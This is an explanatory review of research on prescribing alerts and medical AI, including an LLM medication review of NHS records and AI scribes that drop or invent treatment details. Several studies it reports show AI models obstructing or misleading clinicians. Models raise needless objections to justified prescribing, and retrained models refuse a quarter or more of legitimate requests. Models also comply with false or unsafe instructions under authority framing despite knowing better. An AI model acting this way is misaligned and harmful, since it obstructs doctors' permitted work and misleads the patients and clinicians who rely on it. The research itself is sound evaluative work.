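A trial in Los Angeles used a method between asking and blocking. Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, studied hospital doctors who ordered an HbA1c test within 30 days of the last one, which is rarely long enough for the result to change. An alert showed the earlier result and removed the new order by default, but a doctor could keep the order by clicking "lab still needed". Doctors signed 10 percent of the orders with the alert (18 of 172) and 65 percent without it (104 of 161).

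This effect is at least as large as that of the Philadelphia block, and a doctor with a good reason needed only a click instead of a phone call. Unlike with silent rewriting, the doctor also sees the order being removed. The alert prevented roughly 93 tests, but the researchers did not assess how many of those patients had an unusual reason for one. Doctors clicked "lab still needed" 34 times but never signed 16 of those orders. Only one doctor wrote a comment, saying that the patient had had a pancreas transplant, which is a plausible exception because a new pancreas can change blood sugar quickly.

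A default can also add an order that nobody intended. The kidney disease alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* came with a drug order already ticked, and clinicians signed only about a third of the orders placed this way. One patient later noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a visit summary but had never taken it. The doctor replied that there had probably been a misunderstanding and removed it.

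Flagging dangerous drug pairs can change prescribing even when doctors don't have to respond to the flag. Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar (2026, *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*) randomized about 1,700 doctors in India and highlighted dangerous drug pairs for half of them as they wrote prescriptions. These doctors prescribed 8.6 percent fewer such pairs. They also began to avoid the pairs before any warning appeared, which suggests that they were learning from the flags. But the researchers counted every flagged pair as an error, though they conceded that a few might be justified. One of their examples is spironolactone with telmisartan, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Heart failure guidelines recommend spironolactone together with a drug of telmisartan's type for some patients, as long as someone monitors their potassium. A doctor who learned to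 avoid that pair altogether would make fewer errors by this trial's count but give some patients worse care.

Most trials of prescribing alerts measure what doctors order but not how patients fare. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 13 of them randomized trials. Eight of the 13 found better prescribing, but only three reported patient outcomes. Two of those found a benefit, and the third was the Philadelphia hard-stop trial.

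A trial could separate justified orders from mistaken ones by having a panel judge a sample from both groups without knowing which clinicians had seen the alert. But if the alert asked for a reason, the panel would read explanations for many of that group's orders and none for the other group's, so the prompt could seem to improve decisions when it had only improved the notes. To avoid this, researchers would have to interview clinicians in both groups soon after each order, including the orders they abandoned.

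## An AI medication review on NHS patient records

The alerts in these trials followed fixed rules, most of them about a single test or pair of drugs. A language model can review a patient's whole record, which gives it a better chance of recognizing a justified deviation but also far more to flag. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested this on the records of real patients in northwest England in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. Several of the researchers worked for i.AI, an AI team in the British government.

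The researchers were studying medication safety in general and did not set out to test deliberate deviations. But real prescriptions include many of them, and the researchers published 45 short case descriptions that show what the model did. Such evidence is rare. In a review they cite, only 5 percent of studies of language models in health care used real patient data. Models already do very well on set questions, and *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) found that the best ones outperformed pharmacists at reviewing prescriptions.

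### From 2.1 million patients to 277

The researchers had the linked health records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The average record contained about 1,000 events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, almost all of them coded. The records did not include doctors' free-text notes, but they did include short comments attached to some prescriptions.

The team first checked whether the codes alone could identify patients with a medication problem. After a medication review, staff in English general practices may enter a code for a recommendation to stop a drug or to continue it. Prescriptions should change more often after a recommendation to stop, but the rates of change within three months were almost identical, at 30.8 percent for stop codes and 30.2 percent for continue codes. The codes were evidently a poor guide to what doctors had decided, so the researchers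 asked a clinician with expertise in medication safety to judge each case.

One person could not review thousands of records, so they drew three groups of 100 from a test set of 200,000 patients:

- The first group had met at least one of ten prescribing safety indicators. These are rules that describe known dangers, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a peptic ulcer.
- The second group had met none of the indicators but resembled the first in age, sex, number of prescriptions and contact with their general practice.
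- The third group came from everyone else who had met no indicator. The model had already flagged half of them and left the other half alone.

The team excluded 23 patients because of data problems, leaving 277. Difficult cases make up a much larger share of this sample than of an ordinary practice's patients.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download it, so the researchers could run it inside the secure system that the records were not allowed to leave. The model had no drug reference or guideline to consult and relied on what it had learned in training. For each patient, it listed problems, gave the evidence for them, and proposed an intervention.

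The prompt, the written instructions that came with each record, allowed for several kinds of deviation. It explained that doctors often prescribe the same drug twice to reach a dose that no single tablet provides. It told the model to consider whether the patient was receiving palliative care, and not to demand action over minor departures from guidelines in stable patients or over preventive drugs in very frail ones.

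The prompt also pushed the model to be decisive by requiring each intervention to be a specific act, such as stopping a named drug. Advice to review the heart medicines was too vague, and a referral to a specialist counted only if the model also stated what needed to happen. The researchers wanted to keep the model from simply telling everyone to seek medical advice, but they acknowledge that the requirement may have made it overconfident.

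### Right patient, wrong advice

The clinician's judgments allowed the researchers to grade the model at three levels. A case had to pass each level to reach the next.

| Level | Question | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the model flag a patient who had a problem? | 206 of 206 |
| 2 | Did it identify all the problems, and no false ones? | 121 of 206 |
| 3 | Did it propose the right intervention? | 71 of 121 |

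The model flagged every patient who had a problem, a sensitivity of 100 percent. Of the 71 patients without a problem, it did not flag 59 and wrongly flagged 12, a specificity of 83.1 percent. Its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9 percent), but for only about a third of those who had a problem.

Specificity also understates how often the model objected to acceptable prescribing, because it covers only patients with nothing wrong. For another 57 patients, the model listed false problems alongside real ones, so a doctor would have to work out which to ignore. Including the 12 false alarms, the model raised an unfounded objection for at least 69 patients, a quarter of the sample.

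The third group gives an estimate for more ordinary patients. The model would flag 46 percent of adults who meet no safety indicator, which is close to a million people in Cheshire and Merseyside. The clinician agreed that 46 of the 51 flagged patients in this group needed an intervention. Either much everyday prescribing needs correcting, or the clinician and the model both used a low threshold for what counts as a problem.

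The clinician was less ready to agree with the simple rules. Two of the ten indicators had faulty code. For the other eight, the clinician reviewed 73 flagged patients and rejected the flag in 22 cases, or 30 percent. Agreement varied a lot between rules. The clinician upheld all 15 flags for painkillers in patients with ulcers and for two heart drugs in patients with heart failure, but only 5 of 9 flags for antipsychotics in dementia. Some of the 22 rejected flags probably concerned justified deviations. Normand and colleagues do not report how often the model flagged the same 22 prescriptions, which would have been the study's most direct measure of the model's needless challenges.

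When the clinician upheld the rule, the model identified the specific danger the rule covers in 83 percent of cases. In the rest it flagged the patient for something else, so it missed about one in six of these known dangers despite its perfect sensitivity.

### What went wrong

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
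| Acting before finding out enough | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without asking the specialist who manages it |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting for the patient | 49 | Calling for treatment of an 80-year-old whose blood pressure was acceptable for her age |
| Misunderstanding how British health care works | 30 | Urging insulin for a woman with type 1 diabetes who must already have been getting it from a hospital |
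| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Mistaking a brand of angina drug for an opioid |
| Choosing an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of over several weeks |

The paper describes every cause except factual error as contextual, which makes 153 of the failures, or 86 percent, contextual. But nine of the 51 failures in the first row look more like gaps in knowledge or attention. In those cases the model overlooked a danger, such as a patient taking methotrexate without the folic acid that should go with it. Even without these nine, four-fifths of the failures would be contextual, so a better drug database would have prevented only a minority.

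The model also did worse with complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score fell from 0.83 for patients on four or fewer drugs to 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Guidelines fit patients with many illnesses least well, so doctors have more reason to deviate from them in the cases where the model is least reliable.

A clinician estimated the harm if someone followed the model's advice without checking it, and expected none from 48.3 percent of the failures, mild harm from 43.5 percent and moderate harm from 7.5 percent. Only one failure was potentially severe. It concerned a 76-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat and heart failure who was taking verapamil, a drug that can make heart failure worse. The model advised stopping it immediately. The clinician agreed that the drug was a problem, but would first have found out why she was taking it, because it was probably keeping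 her heart rate under control. The prompt may have contributed to this error, because its example of a correct intervention began with the words "Stop verapamil immediately".

### The woman who had come off four heart drugs

An 80-year-old woman in the study had coronary heart disease, heart failure, chronic kidney disease and documented frailty. Nine months earlier she had come off aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker. The model listed each missing drug as a problem and advised restarting all four. The reviewing clinician thought restarting them might be right for someone younger and more robust, but saw the withdrawal as appropriate planning for the end of her life.

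Normand and colleagues do not report who stopped the drugs or whether anyone recorded a reason. Four heart drugs ended together, which suggests a decision more than an oversight, but the patient may have refused them or her repeat prescriptions may have lapsed. The clinician had to infer the intention from her condition, as van der Lei's reviewers did with blood pressure patients in the Netherlands. The deviation was therefore probably deliberate, and one reviewer considered it justified.

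The model had much the same information as the clinician. The patient's record contained a frailty index of 0.33 and an estimated 69 percent risk of death, and the prompt included a request for restraint with preventive drugs in very frail patients. Missing notes alone can't explain why the model recommended all four.

Still, it isn't obvious that software should have ignored the withdrawal. A short life expectancy weakens the case for aspirin and a statin, but ACE inhibitors and beta-blockers can also ease symptoms in some kinds of heart failure and keep patients out of the hospital, which may matter a great deal to someone in her last year. According to *Heart Failure in Older Adults*, guidelines don't give concrete recommendations on when to stop these drugs. The best response was probably to ask whether the withdrawal was intended and how she had felt since, but the prompt called for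 an action that would resolve the problem, which left little room for questions.

Withdrawals like hers are common. *Deprescribing in cardiometabolic conditions in older patients*, a systematic review, describes a study of 13,844 US veterans over 65 who had limited life expectancy and a history of heart disease or stroke. Aspirin was withdrawn in 27 percent of them. A program that treated every missing aspirin prescription as an omission would have flagged more than 3,700 of these patients.

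The model made the opposite mistake with two other patients. An 87-year-old man with dementia was still taking simvastatin and aspirin although he was on the palliative care register, a list of people nearing the end of life. The model found other problems in his record but did not question either drug. The clinician would have questioned the value of the simvastatin. An 84-year-old man on the same register took a high dose of atorvastatin. The model suggested only a lower dose, but the clinician would have stopped the drug if the patient agreed.

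Three patients are too few to establish a pattern, but in each case the model's advice stayed close to the usual treatment for the diagnosis, recommending usual drugs the patient wasn't taking and accepting those already prescribed. Making the model object less often would not correct this. It might have spared the woman a needless challenge, but it would have left both men on drugs that probably no longer helped them.

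### Two tablets, one dose

A 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, because her doctor intended a daily dose of 3.75 mg and no single tablet provides it. The model flagged the prescriptions as duplicates and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, which would have cut her dose by a third. Another patient took 2 mg and 4 mg tablets of perindopril, and the model recommended replacing them with one 6 mg tablet, which does not exist.

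This error was common, and the researchers attribute it to the scarcity of such prescribing conventions in the models' training text. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the prompt described this convention and the model still did not apply it. Conventional software could do part of the job by adding up the strengths and checking which tablets exist, but it could not tell whether 3.75 mg was the dose the doctor wanted.

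In three other cases, the record itself contained the explanation:

- A 95-year-old man had prescriptions for both ramipril and quinapril, which are too similar to take together. A comment stated that he would get ramipril only until quinapril was back in stock. The model warned of a dangerous combination.
- An 84-year-old woman taking simvastatin needed an antibiotic. Her prescription carried a note to stop the simvastatin during the course. The model objected that she was still taking it.
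- A pregnant 30-year-old had prescriptions for 225 mg and 150 mg of venlafaxine, an antidepressant. The higher dose had replaced the lower one, and the record noted that she was not taking both. The model added them together and recommended stopping both, which would have left her without the drug.

These comments served as recorded exceptions, but the model still raised a needless challenge. This suggests that access to doctors' notes would not be enough unless the model also gave them proper weight. However, the published cases are all failures, so they do not show how often the model read a similar comment and correctly raised no challenge.

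### How far to trust the grades

The clinician could see the model's answer while judging each case, which makes agreement more likely. To estimate the effect, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. Patients it flagged the first time were flagged again in 96.4 percent of later runs, but those it had not flagged stayed unflagged in only 62.9 percent. By the researchers' calculation, a model this inconsistent should have matched the correct answers in about 88 percent of cases. The clinician agreed with it in 95.7 percent, probably because seeing its answers influenced their judgment.

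For this reason, the perfect sensitivity is the most doubtful result. It would have fallen only if the clinician had found a problem in a patient the model had cleared. The clinician found problems the model had missed in patients it had flagged for something else, but none in the 59 patients it had not flagged. The reruns also matter for everyday use, because a doctor who repeated the review the next day could receive a new objection to a prescription that had passed the first time.

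At least one of the clinician's verdicts looks wrong. The model had recommended a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease. The clinician rejected this because her ten-year risk score was 7.8 percent, below the 10 percent threshold for a statin. But British guidelines apply that threshold to people who do not yet have heart disease, and recommend a statin for those who do, whatever their score. The model seems to have been right about the drug, although the dose it recommended was lower than usual. A second reviewer might have caught the clinician's apparent mistake, but access rules and a deadline of less than a month made it hard to add one.

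The missing notes limited the reviewing clinician as well as the model. Doctors may have good reasons for a decision that never reach the coded record, as in van der Lei's small study. If the model and the reviewing clinician both objected to such a decision, the NHS study counted a needless challenge as a correct finding.

The model's age also matters. The researchers compared the model with some alternatives, using another model to grade the answers from 0 to 1.

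| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, medium reasoning effort | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 0.435 |
| gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version | 0.334 |
| MedGemma 27B, a Google model trained on medical material | 0.239 |

The comparison favors the model in the first row, because the answer key came from the clinician's comments on that model's output. Even so, more reasoning brought more false alarms, and medical training did not make up for a weaker model. All of these models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, which would probably make fewer factual errors. How those newer models would handle deviations is harder to predict without a similar test that uses full notes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial, comes closer to such a test because its model read clinicians' own documentation. Its panel judged about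 92 percent of 1,000 pieces of advice at least mostly safe and appropriate.

### A checker that objected to salt water

A hospital prescription checker made a similar error even though it could read clinical notes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues built it around a database of facts from drug package inserts and similar documents (*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, 2026). A language model divides the check into small tasks, such as verifying a dose. Fixed rules turn each task into a database query, and a model then writes a report that cites the source of every finding. If the check requires a fact that the record lacks, such as kidney function, the report lists it as missing.

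The researchers tested it on 100 real hospital patients, with five questions about each. A senior pharmacist who could consult the same database found 37 problems, which served as the answer key. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Problems found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist, working from memory | 17 | 0 |
| The hospital's older rule-based software | 25 | 23 |
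| The new checker | 26 | 9 |

The pharmacist used the checker's database to produce the answer key, so the key favored the checker. It also favored the pharmacist, who was unlikely to contradict their own earlier review when producing the key.

Most of the checker's false alarms concerned indications, the reasons for giving a drug. Fewer than half of its objections about indications were correct. One cause was saline, the sterile salt water that hospital staff use to dissolve drugs and flush intravenous lines. Package inserts do not list these uses as therapeutic indications, so the checker reported that the patient had no reason to receive it. No clinician would regard flushing a line as a deviation. The checker made this error because, like Gemini with the cystic fibrosis drug, it treated a product document as a complete list of acceptable uses.

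Reading the notes did help with problems that depended on a patient's special circumstances, such as frailty or weak kidneys. The new checker found most of these, and the older software found none. The checker had the facts about the patient but lacked facts about hospital routine that nobody had written down. Zhu and colleagues plan to add such routines to the database. That would cover saline, but someone would have to notice each of the other routines before it could be added.

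### The diuretic that needed to go down

The 87-year-old woman whose case Kaul and Khurshid gave to OpenEvidence was in a prescribing cascade. *Prescribing Cascade as a Therapeutic Error*, a 2026 review, explains that a cascade begins when someone mistakes a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes another drug to treat it. In her case, diltiazem had led to a furosemide prescription, which had led to one for potassium tablets.

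Furosemide is a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water. According to NEJM Journal Watch, diuretics usually do little for swelling caused by drugs in diltiazem's class, because this swelling probably comes from widened small arteries rather than excess fluid in the blood. OpenEvidence nevertheless suggested raising her furosemide from 40 mg to 80 mg a day or more. It suggested counseling to address her missed medicines.

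*Optimizing Medications in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease*, the original case report by Ha, Meyer and colleagues, describes how a pharmacist and a cardiologist worked together to undo the cascade, after which her symptoms improved notably. One success does not prove that the guideline's plan would have failed. Her weakened heart could also have caused swelling, and spironolactone, one of the drugs OpenEvidence's plan added, tends to raise potassium. But a sound answer would have considered diltiazem as a possible cause of the swelling before doubling the diuretic.

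Kaul and Khurshid put the same question to two newer OpenAI products, and neither recognized the cascade. ChatGPT for Healthcare suggested temporarily increasing the diuretic. ChatGPT for Clinicians came closer to the treating team's plan. It advised once-daily medicines where possible, warned against raising the diuretic aggressively in a woman with low potassium and an unsteady gait, and recommended stopping diltiazem because the drug can harm a weakened heart. A doctor who followed that advice would have removed a cause of the swelling without realizing it, and might have kept her on the full dose of furosemide after she no longer needed it.

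## Models that accept or rewrite unusual instructions without comment

The model in the NHS study raised unfounded objections to the treatment of about a quarter of patients. A model can also fail silently, by accepting a mistaken deviation or rewriting a justified one. Several teams have measured acceptance directly by giving models false or unsafe instructions. The evidence on rewriting is weaker and comes mainly from studies of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note.

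### False advice in discharge notes

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested nine language models with more than a million prompts. The prompts used real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added to each, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked. The researchers worded this material in several ways, some neutral and some emotional or leading. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the results in February 2026. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance.

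According to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*, the models repeated the Reddit myths only 9 percent of the time but accepted claims in clinical language more often. Appeals to authority led to further errors. In one version of the prompt, the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation, then asked whether the model considered it medically correct. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while some others had susceptibility rates as high as 63.6 percent.

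A doctor's deliberate deviation usually reaches software in the kind of language these models accepted most readily. That works well when the deviation is justified. But the models also accepted the cold milk instruction, which came with no reason, so a model's acceptance of an order is poor evidence that it has evaluated the order.

All the planted recommendations were false, so a model that rejected everything unusual would have done very well. The experiment measures missed errors but not needless challenges. It may also underestimate silent acceptance in everyday use, because the senior clinician prompt asked for an opinion. A model that only has to summarize a note has less reason to comment on its contents.

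The same group had reported a similar weakness six months earlier. According to Medical Economics (2025), six models tested on 300 invented cases elaborated on made-up diseases, laboratory values or signs in up to 83 percent of cases. A cautionary prompt lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem.

### Complying despite knowing better

*Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, from Mass General Brigham, describes a study that ruled out lack of knowledge as the reason models accepted one kind of bad instruction. The researchers first confirmed that five models could match brand-name drugs with their generic names, then made 50 requests that contradicted this knowledge. In one, they claimed that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, although the two are the same drug.

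Three GPT models complied every time. The lowest compliance rate, 42 percent, came from a version of Meta's Llama designed to withhold medical advice. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and prompted them to recall the relevant facts first, the GPT models rejected 94 percent of the requests and gave the right reason. These models are old, and current ones may well do better without such prompts. But the experiment shows that a model can have the knowledge to catch a mistake and not use it unless prompted to.

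After the researchers further trained two of the models on examples of correct refusals, those models rejected 99 to 100 percent of the illogical requests. Mass General Brigham reports that the training did not make them reject reasonable requests, and that they still did well on ten tests of general and medical knowledge. But in a newsletter account of what appears to be the same study, *three frontier models were asked*, one retrained model complied with only 15 of 20 requests where complying was correct, and the other with 12. Some of those requests were based on real drug safety recalls. Twenty requests are too few for a precise rate, but refusing a quarter or more of legitimate requests would be a serious problem in a clinic. Medical exam questions would not reveal it, because they contain no instructions that a model might refuse. The retrained models did at least explain their refusals,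 so a doctor could see the objection and answer it.

### Reminders to be careful

In September 2026 the Mount Sinai group published a study in *Communications Medicine* on how models respond to unsafe instructions. Each case ended with a choice of four actions: carrying out the instruction fully, carrying it out in part, declining it and following the proper plan, or escalating the matter to someone else. The first two were classed as harmful and the last two as safe. In one case, a hospital worker is asked to go ahead with a procedure on a 65-year-old man without formal consent, to keep the day's procedures on schedule.

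The researchers used 501 cases generated from 50 templates and another 100 adapted from real discharge plans. They varied the pressure on the model, for example by adding an order from a senior doctor, a threat of a bad evaluation or a promise to take the blame. Some prompts contained a short safety reminder. One version stressed checking consent and identity, and told the model to escalate if it could not verify an instruction.

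*Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the reminders reduced harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 percent and helped 19 of the 20 models. The supplement to the preprint, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, breaks the answers down further, and the percentages below are averages calculated from its counts.

| Model's choice | All cases, no reminder | All cases, reminder | Real discharge plans, no reminder | Real discharge plans, reminder |
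|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16.6 | 10.1 | 46.6 | 24.5 |
| Decline or follow the proper plan | 57.6 | 51.2 | 32.3 | 41.6 |
| Escalate | 25.8 | 38.7 | 21.0 | 33.9 |

The models did much worse on the cases from real discharge plans, and the reminders helped more there. Across all cases, escalation rose by 13 points while harmful choices fell by only 6.5. About half of the extra escalations therefore replaced answers that were already safe. In a hospital, each extra escalation would take up a colleague's time.

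The researchers grouped verification with the other safe actions, so their counts do not show how often a model chose to verify an instruction. They also did not let the models ask the clinician for a reason, which is often the most useful response to a deviation.

None of the instructions was a justified deviation. The people giving them wanted to save time, free up appointments or avoid paperwork. In one case, the discharge plan recommended a daily laxative, and the model was asked to leave it out "to simplify discharge", which the researchers counted as harmful. The same instruction would have been right if the patient had developed diarrhea overnight, but the study included no such case. The experiment therefore could not detect whether the reminders also made models challenge good instructions more often.

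Pressure from a senior doctor made little difference. Without a reminder, the models made harmful choices in 17.6 percent of cases when a senior doctor gave the order and 16.1 percent with no added pressure. In this test, they complied mostly because someone had asked. Pressure from patients may matter more. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) had simulated emergency patients try to persuade 20 models to provide inappropriate care, such as unnecessary scans. Some models never gave in and others always did, and a model's general ability poorly predicted whether it would give in.

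Nordqvist also reports that when the Mount Sinai researchers repeated a prompt ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in only 80.4 percent of cases. A model could therefore accept a doctor's instruction one day and object to it the next.

In *ClinAuth*'s 20,000 simulations, models reviewed treatments proposed by an attending physician and controlled access to the patient's record. They refused 17.08 percent of the correct treatments and allowed 37.33 percent of the fatal errors, so models that allow many dangerous orders can still obstruct good ones. The refusal rate is only a rough guide to how often models would challenge a justified deviation from guidelines, because correct treatments are not necessarily deviations.

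### When the doctor gives a reason

A doctor who deviates from a guideline on purpose can often explain why, and the model has to consider that explanation without simply adopting it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied how a doctor's reasoning changes a model's answers. They tested eight models at 21 settings, using 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

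Each model first analyzed the case alone. It then received the case again with a doctor's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. The expert version included the correct diagnosis. The misleading version left it out and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them harmful.

On average, the expert list raised the share of answers containing the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and the misleading list lowered it by 5.4 points. Some of the gain probably came from copying, since the expert list included the correct diagnosis. The loss varied widely between models. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and barely fell for Gemini 3 Pro.

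Deviations are usually about treatment or tests, so the results for next steps are more relevant to them. Clinicians had graded each harmful step by the worst injury it could cause.

| Model | Repeated steps that could cause mild harm | Repeated steps that could cause death |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 59.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning effort | 39.0% | 11.1% |

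Deference explains only part of this. Gemini's overlap with the harmful steps hardly increased after it saw the doctor's list, so it would probably have suggested many of them anyway. GPT-4o's overlap, however, rose by about 34 points.

Lopez and colleagues call this effect content steering. The doctor's suggestions reappear in the model's answer as if the model had arrived at them independently. This can be worse than saying nothing, because a doctor who is unsure about an unusual plan may see it among the model's recommendations and mistake it for a second opinion.

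Running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1 to 5.3 percent on average. Changing the prompt also helped, most of all when it said that the clinician was uncertain. In the three models tested this way, this statement recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input.

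A confident doctor may therefore get less scrutiny than a hesitant one, and doctors who deviate on purpose tend to be confident. Software could present every plan to the model as tentative, whatever the doctor's tone. But Lopez and colleagues did not test justified deviations from guidelines, so it is unclear whether this framing would also lead models to discount good reasons for deviating.

### How an unusual dose can disappear

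A model that drafts notes poses a different risk, because it can change the doctor's plan instead of accepting it. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it.

Suppose a 70-year-old woman needs an antidepressant, but two earlier ones made her so agitated that she stopped taking them. The usual starting dose of sertraline is 50 mg a day. Her doctor deliberately prescribes 12.5 mg and plans to raise the dose by 12.5 mg every three weeks.

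1. The doctor tells her to take a quarter of a tablet and explains the schedule. Neither of them mentions the earlier drugs, because both know the story.
2. The scribe drafts "Start sertraline, increase as tolerated."
3. The doctor skims the draft between patients, sees nothing false in it and signs.
4. Four weeks later, a colleague sees that she takes only 25 mg. The prescription shows the dose but not the reason for it. The colleague assumes that someone forgot to increase it and prescribes 50 mg.

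If the scribe had written "50 mg", that would have been silent rewriting in the strict sense. Here it only left out the dose, but the colleague filled in the usual one, so the patient ends up on the same dose either way.

The first step of this example is probably common. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analyzed 30,000 visits documented with a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45 percent of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one addition that the model could not have known from its input, such as information from a recent test result or an unrecorded conversation. They did not count how many of these additions were reasons for a treatment, but a reason that nobody says aloud appears in the note only if the doctor types it in.

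Training a scribe on such corrections can make its notes less reliable. In tests on partly synthetic hospital summaries, Jeong and colleagues found that models trained on unfiltered edits produced more unsupported content. A scribe trained this way might learn that unusual doses come with explanations and start inventing them. An invented reason would be more dangerous than a missing one because a colleague reading it would have no cause to ask about the dose.

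### What scribes get wrong

The most direct evidence of altered plans comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). Physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes from their own visits in the summer of 2024. They found omissions in 18 percent of the drafts and invented statements in 11.5 percent. They judged that 5.3 percent contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

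In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. An AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for errors and discarded those it considered unimportant. The same model and one from another developer then tried to refute each of the other errors, and a third model settled disagreements. After these checks, at least one error remained in 31.3 percent of the notes. A physician on the team later checked 21 of the remaining errors and upheld 20.

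Both studies include changes to treatment plans.

| Study | Doctor's plan | Draft note |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Continue a drug only under certain conditions | "Take for one month" |
| Taylor and colleagues | A plan that did not call for a higher dose on improvement | "Increase dose if symptoms improve" |
| Taylor and colleagues | Something other than the current metformin dose | Continue the current dose |
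| Fox and colleagues | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
| Fox and colleagues | A wrist brace, after the doctor withdrew a suggested thumb splint | Thumb splint applied |
| Fox and colleagues | A choice between two antibiotics | Both antibiotics prescribed |

The metformin error received the highest severity rating. It also resembles silent rewriting, because a draft that continues the old dose erases the doctor's decision. However, Taylor and colleagues do not report why the doctor decided against that dose, so the decision may not have deviated from any guideline.

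One product that Fox and colleagues tested had a fault similar to losing the reason for a decision. In 22 consultations, its notes left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud. In one, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the resulting advice without the diagnosis, so the next reader would not know what the advice was for.

Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco have reported similar problems with an AI scribe. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes comments that doctors sent through the scribe's app. Medication was the largest topic, with 72 comments, or 18.5 percent of those left after the researchers removed complaints unrelated to safety. Doctors complained about wrong drug names and doses, and about missing detail on titration, the stepwise adjustment of a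 dose. One complaint was that instructions for tapering a drug were not detailed enough.

These comments show that doctors encounter the problem in practice, but not how often. Only 55 of the 470 doctors sent comments, and one of them sent 151. Many doctors probably fix errors without reporting them.

### Do drafts drift toward the guideline?

Most doses in the text that models learn from are usual ones, so drafting errors might tend to turn unusual plans into usual ones. The examples so far don't show whether this happens. The note that halved the paracetamol moved away from the usual dose, since the doctor had described two tablets as the full dose. A thumb splint is no more standard than a wrist brace. Only one example, "Take for one month", looks like a typical instruction replacing a specific one.

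A few other reports are just as ambiguous. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe processing simulated medication histories recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known", the usual entry. It also recorded a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic's report, describes a draft that included advice to continue chemotherapy after a patient had only talked about having had cancer. Cancer patients are commonly given that advice, but the cardiologist had not given it.

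The strongest evidence against a general drift is *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (Hier, Carrithers and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 rewrote 1,618 neurology notes with standard terms and headings. The researchers compared 20 of the notes closely with the originals and found no lost clinical detail. But they had told GPT-4 to keep all the data, which a scribe cannot do with a long conversation. Finding no losses in 20 notes is also compatible with losses in up to about one note in seven, and the researchers did not look specifically at unusual doses.

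None of these studies compared errors in usual and unusual plans. A direct test could use pairs of recorded consultations that differ only in the dose and the reason for it. If scribes got 12.5 mg wrong more often than 50 mg, and tended to write 50 mg instead, that would be good evidence that they silently change doses to match the guideline. Equal error rates with no consistent direction would suggest general inaccuracy, which needs a different remedy.

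### Errors that are hard to see

The doctor who signs the note is the safeguard against all of these errors. At Davis, doctors changed a median of 9 percent of the words in a draft and left 14.9 percent of drafts unedited. Some of those needed no changes, since two-thirds of the drafts that doctors rated had no problems. Taylor and colleagues did not measure how many errors remained in the signed notes.

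Missing information is harder to catch than false information. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) explains that a doctor can see a wrong statement and delete it, but has to remember the visit to notice that something is missing. It also cites a review of nearly 13,000 sentences, in which omissions were more than twice as common as invented statements (3.45 versus 1.47 percent). In the sertraline example, the doctor would have to notice that "increase as tolerated" leaves out some of what was said.

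Automated checks have the same weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models that check notes are better at confirming what a note contains than at detecting what it lacks. They improve when given a list of facts and asked whether each one is in the note. For an unusual prescription, the list would need to include the exact dose, the schedule and the reason. The check could then catch a missing reason only if the doctor had said it aloud during the visit.

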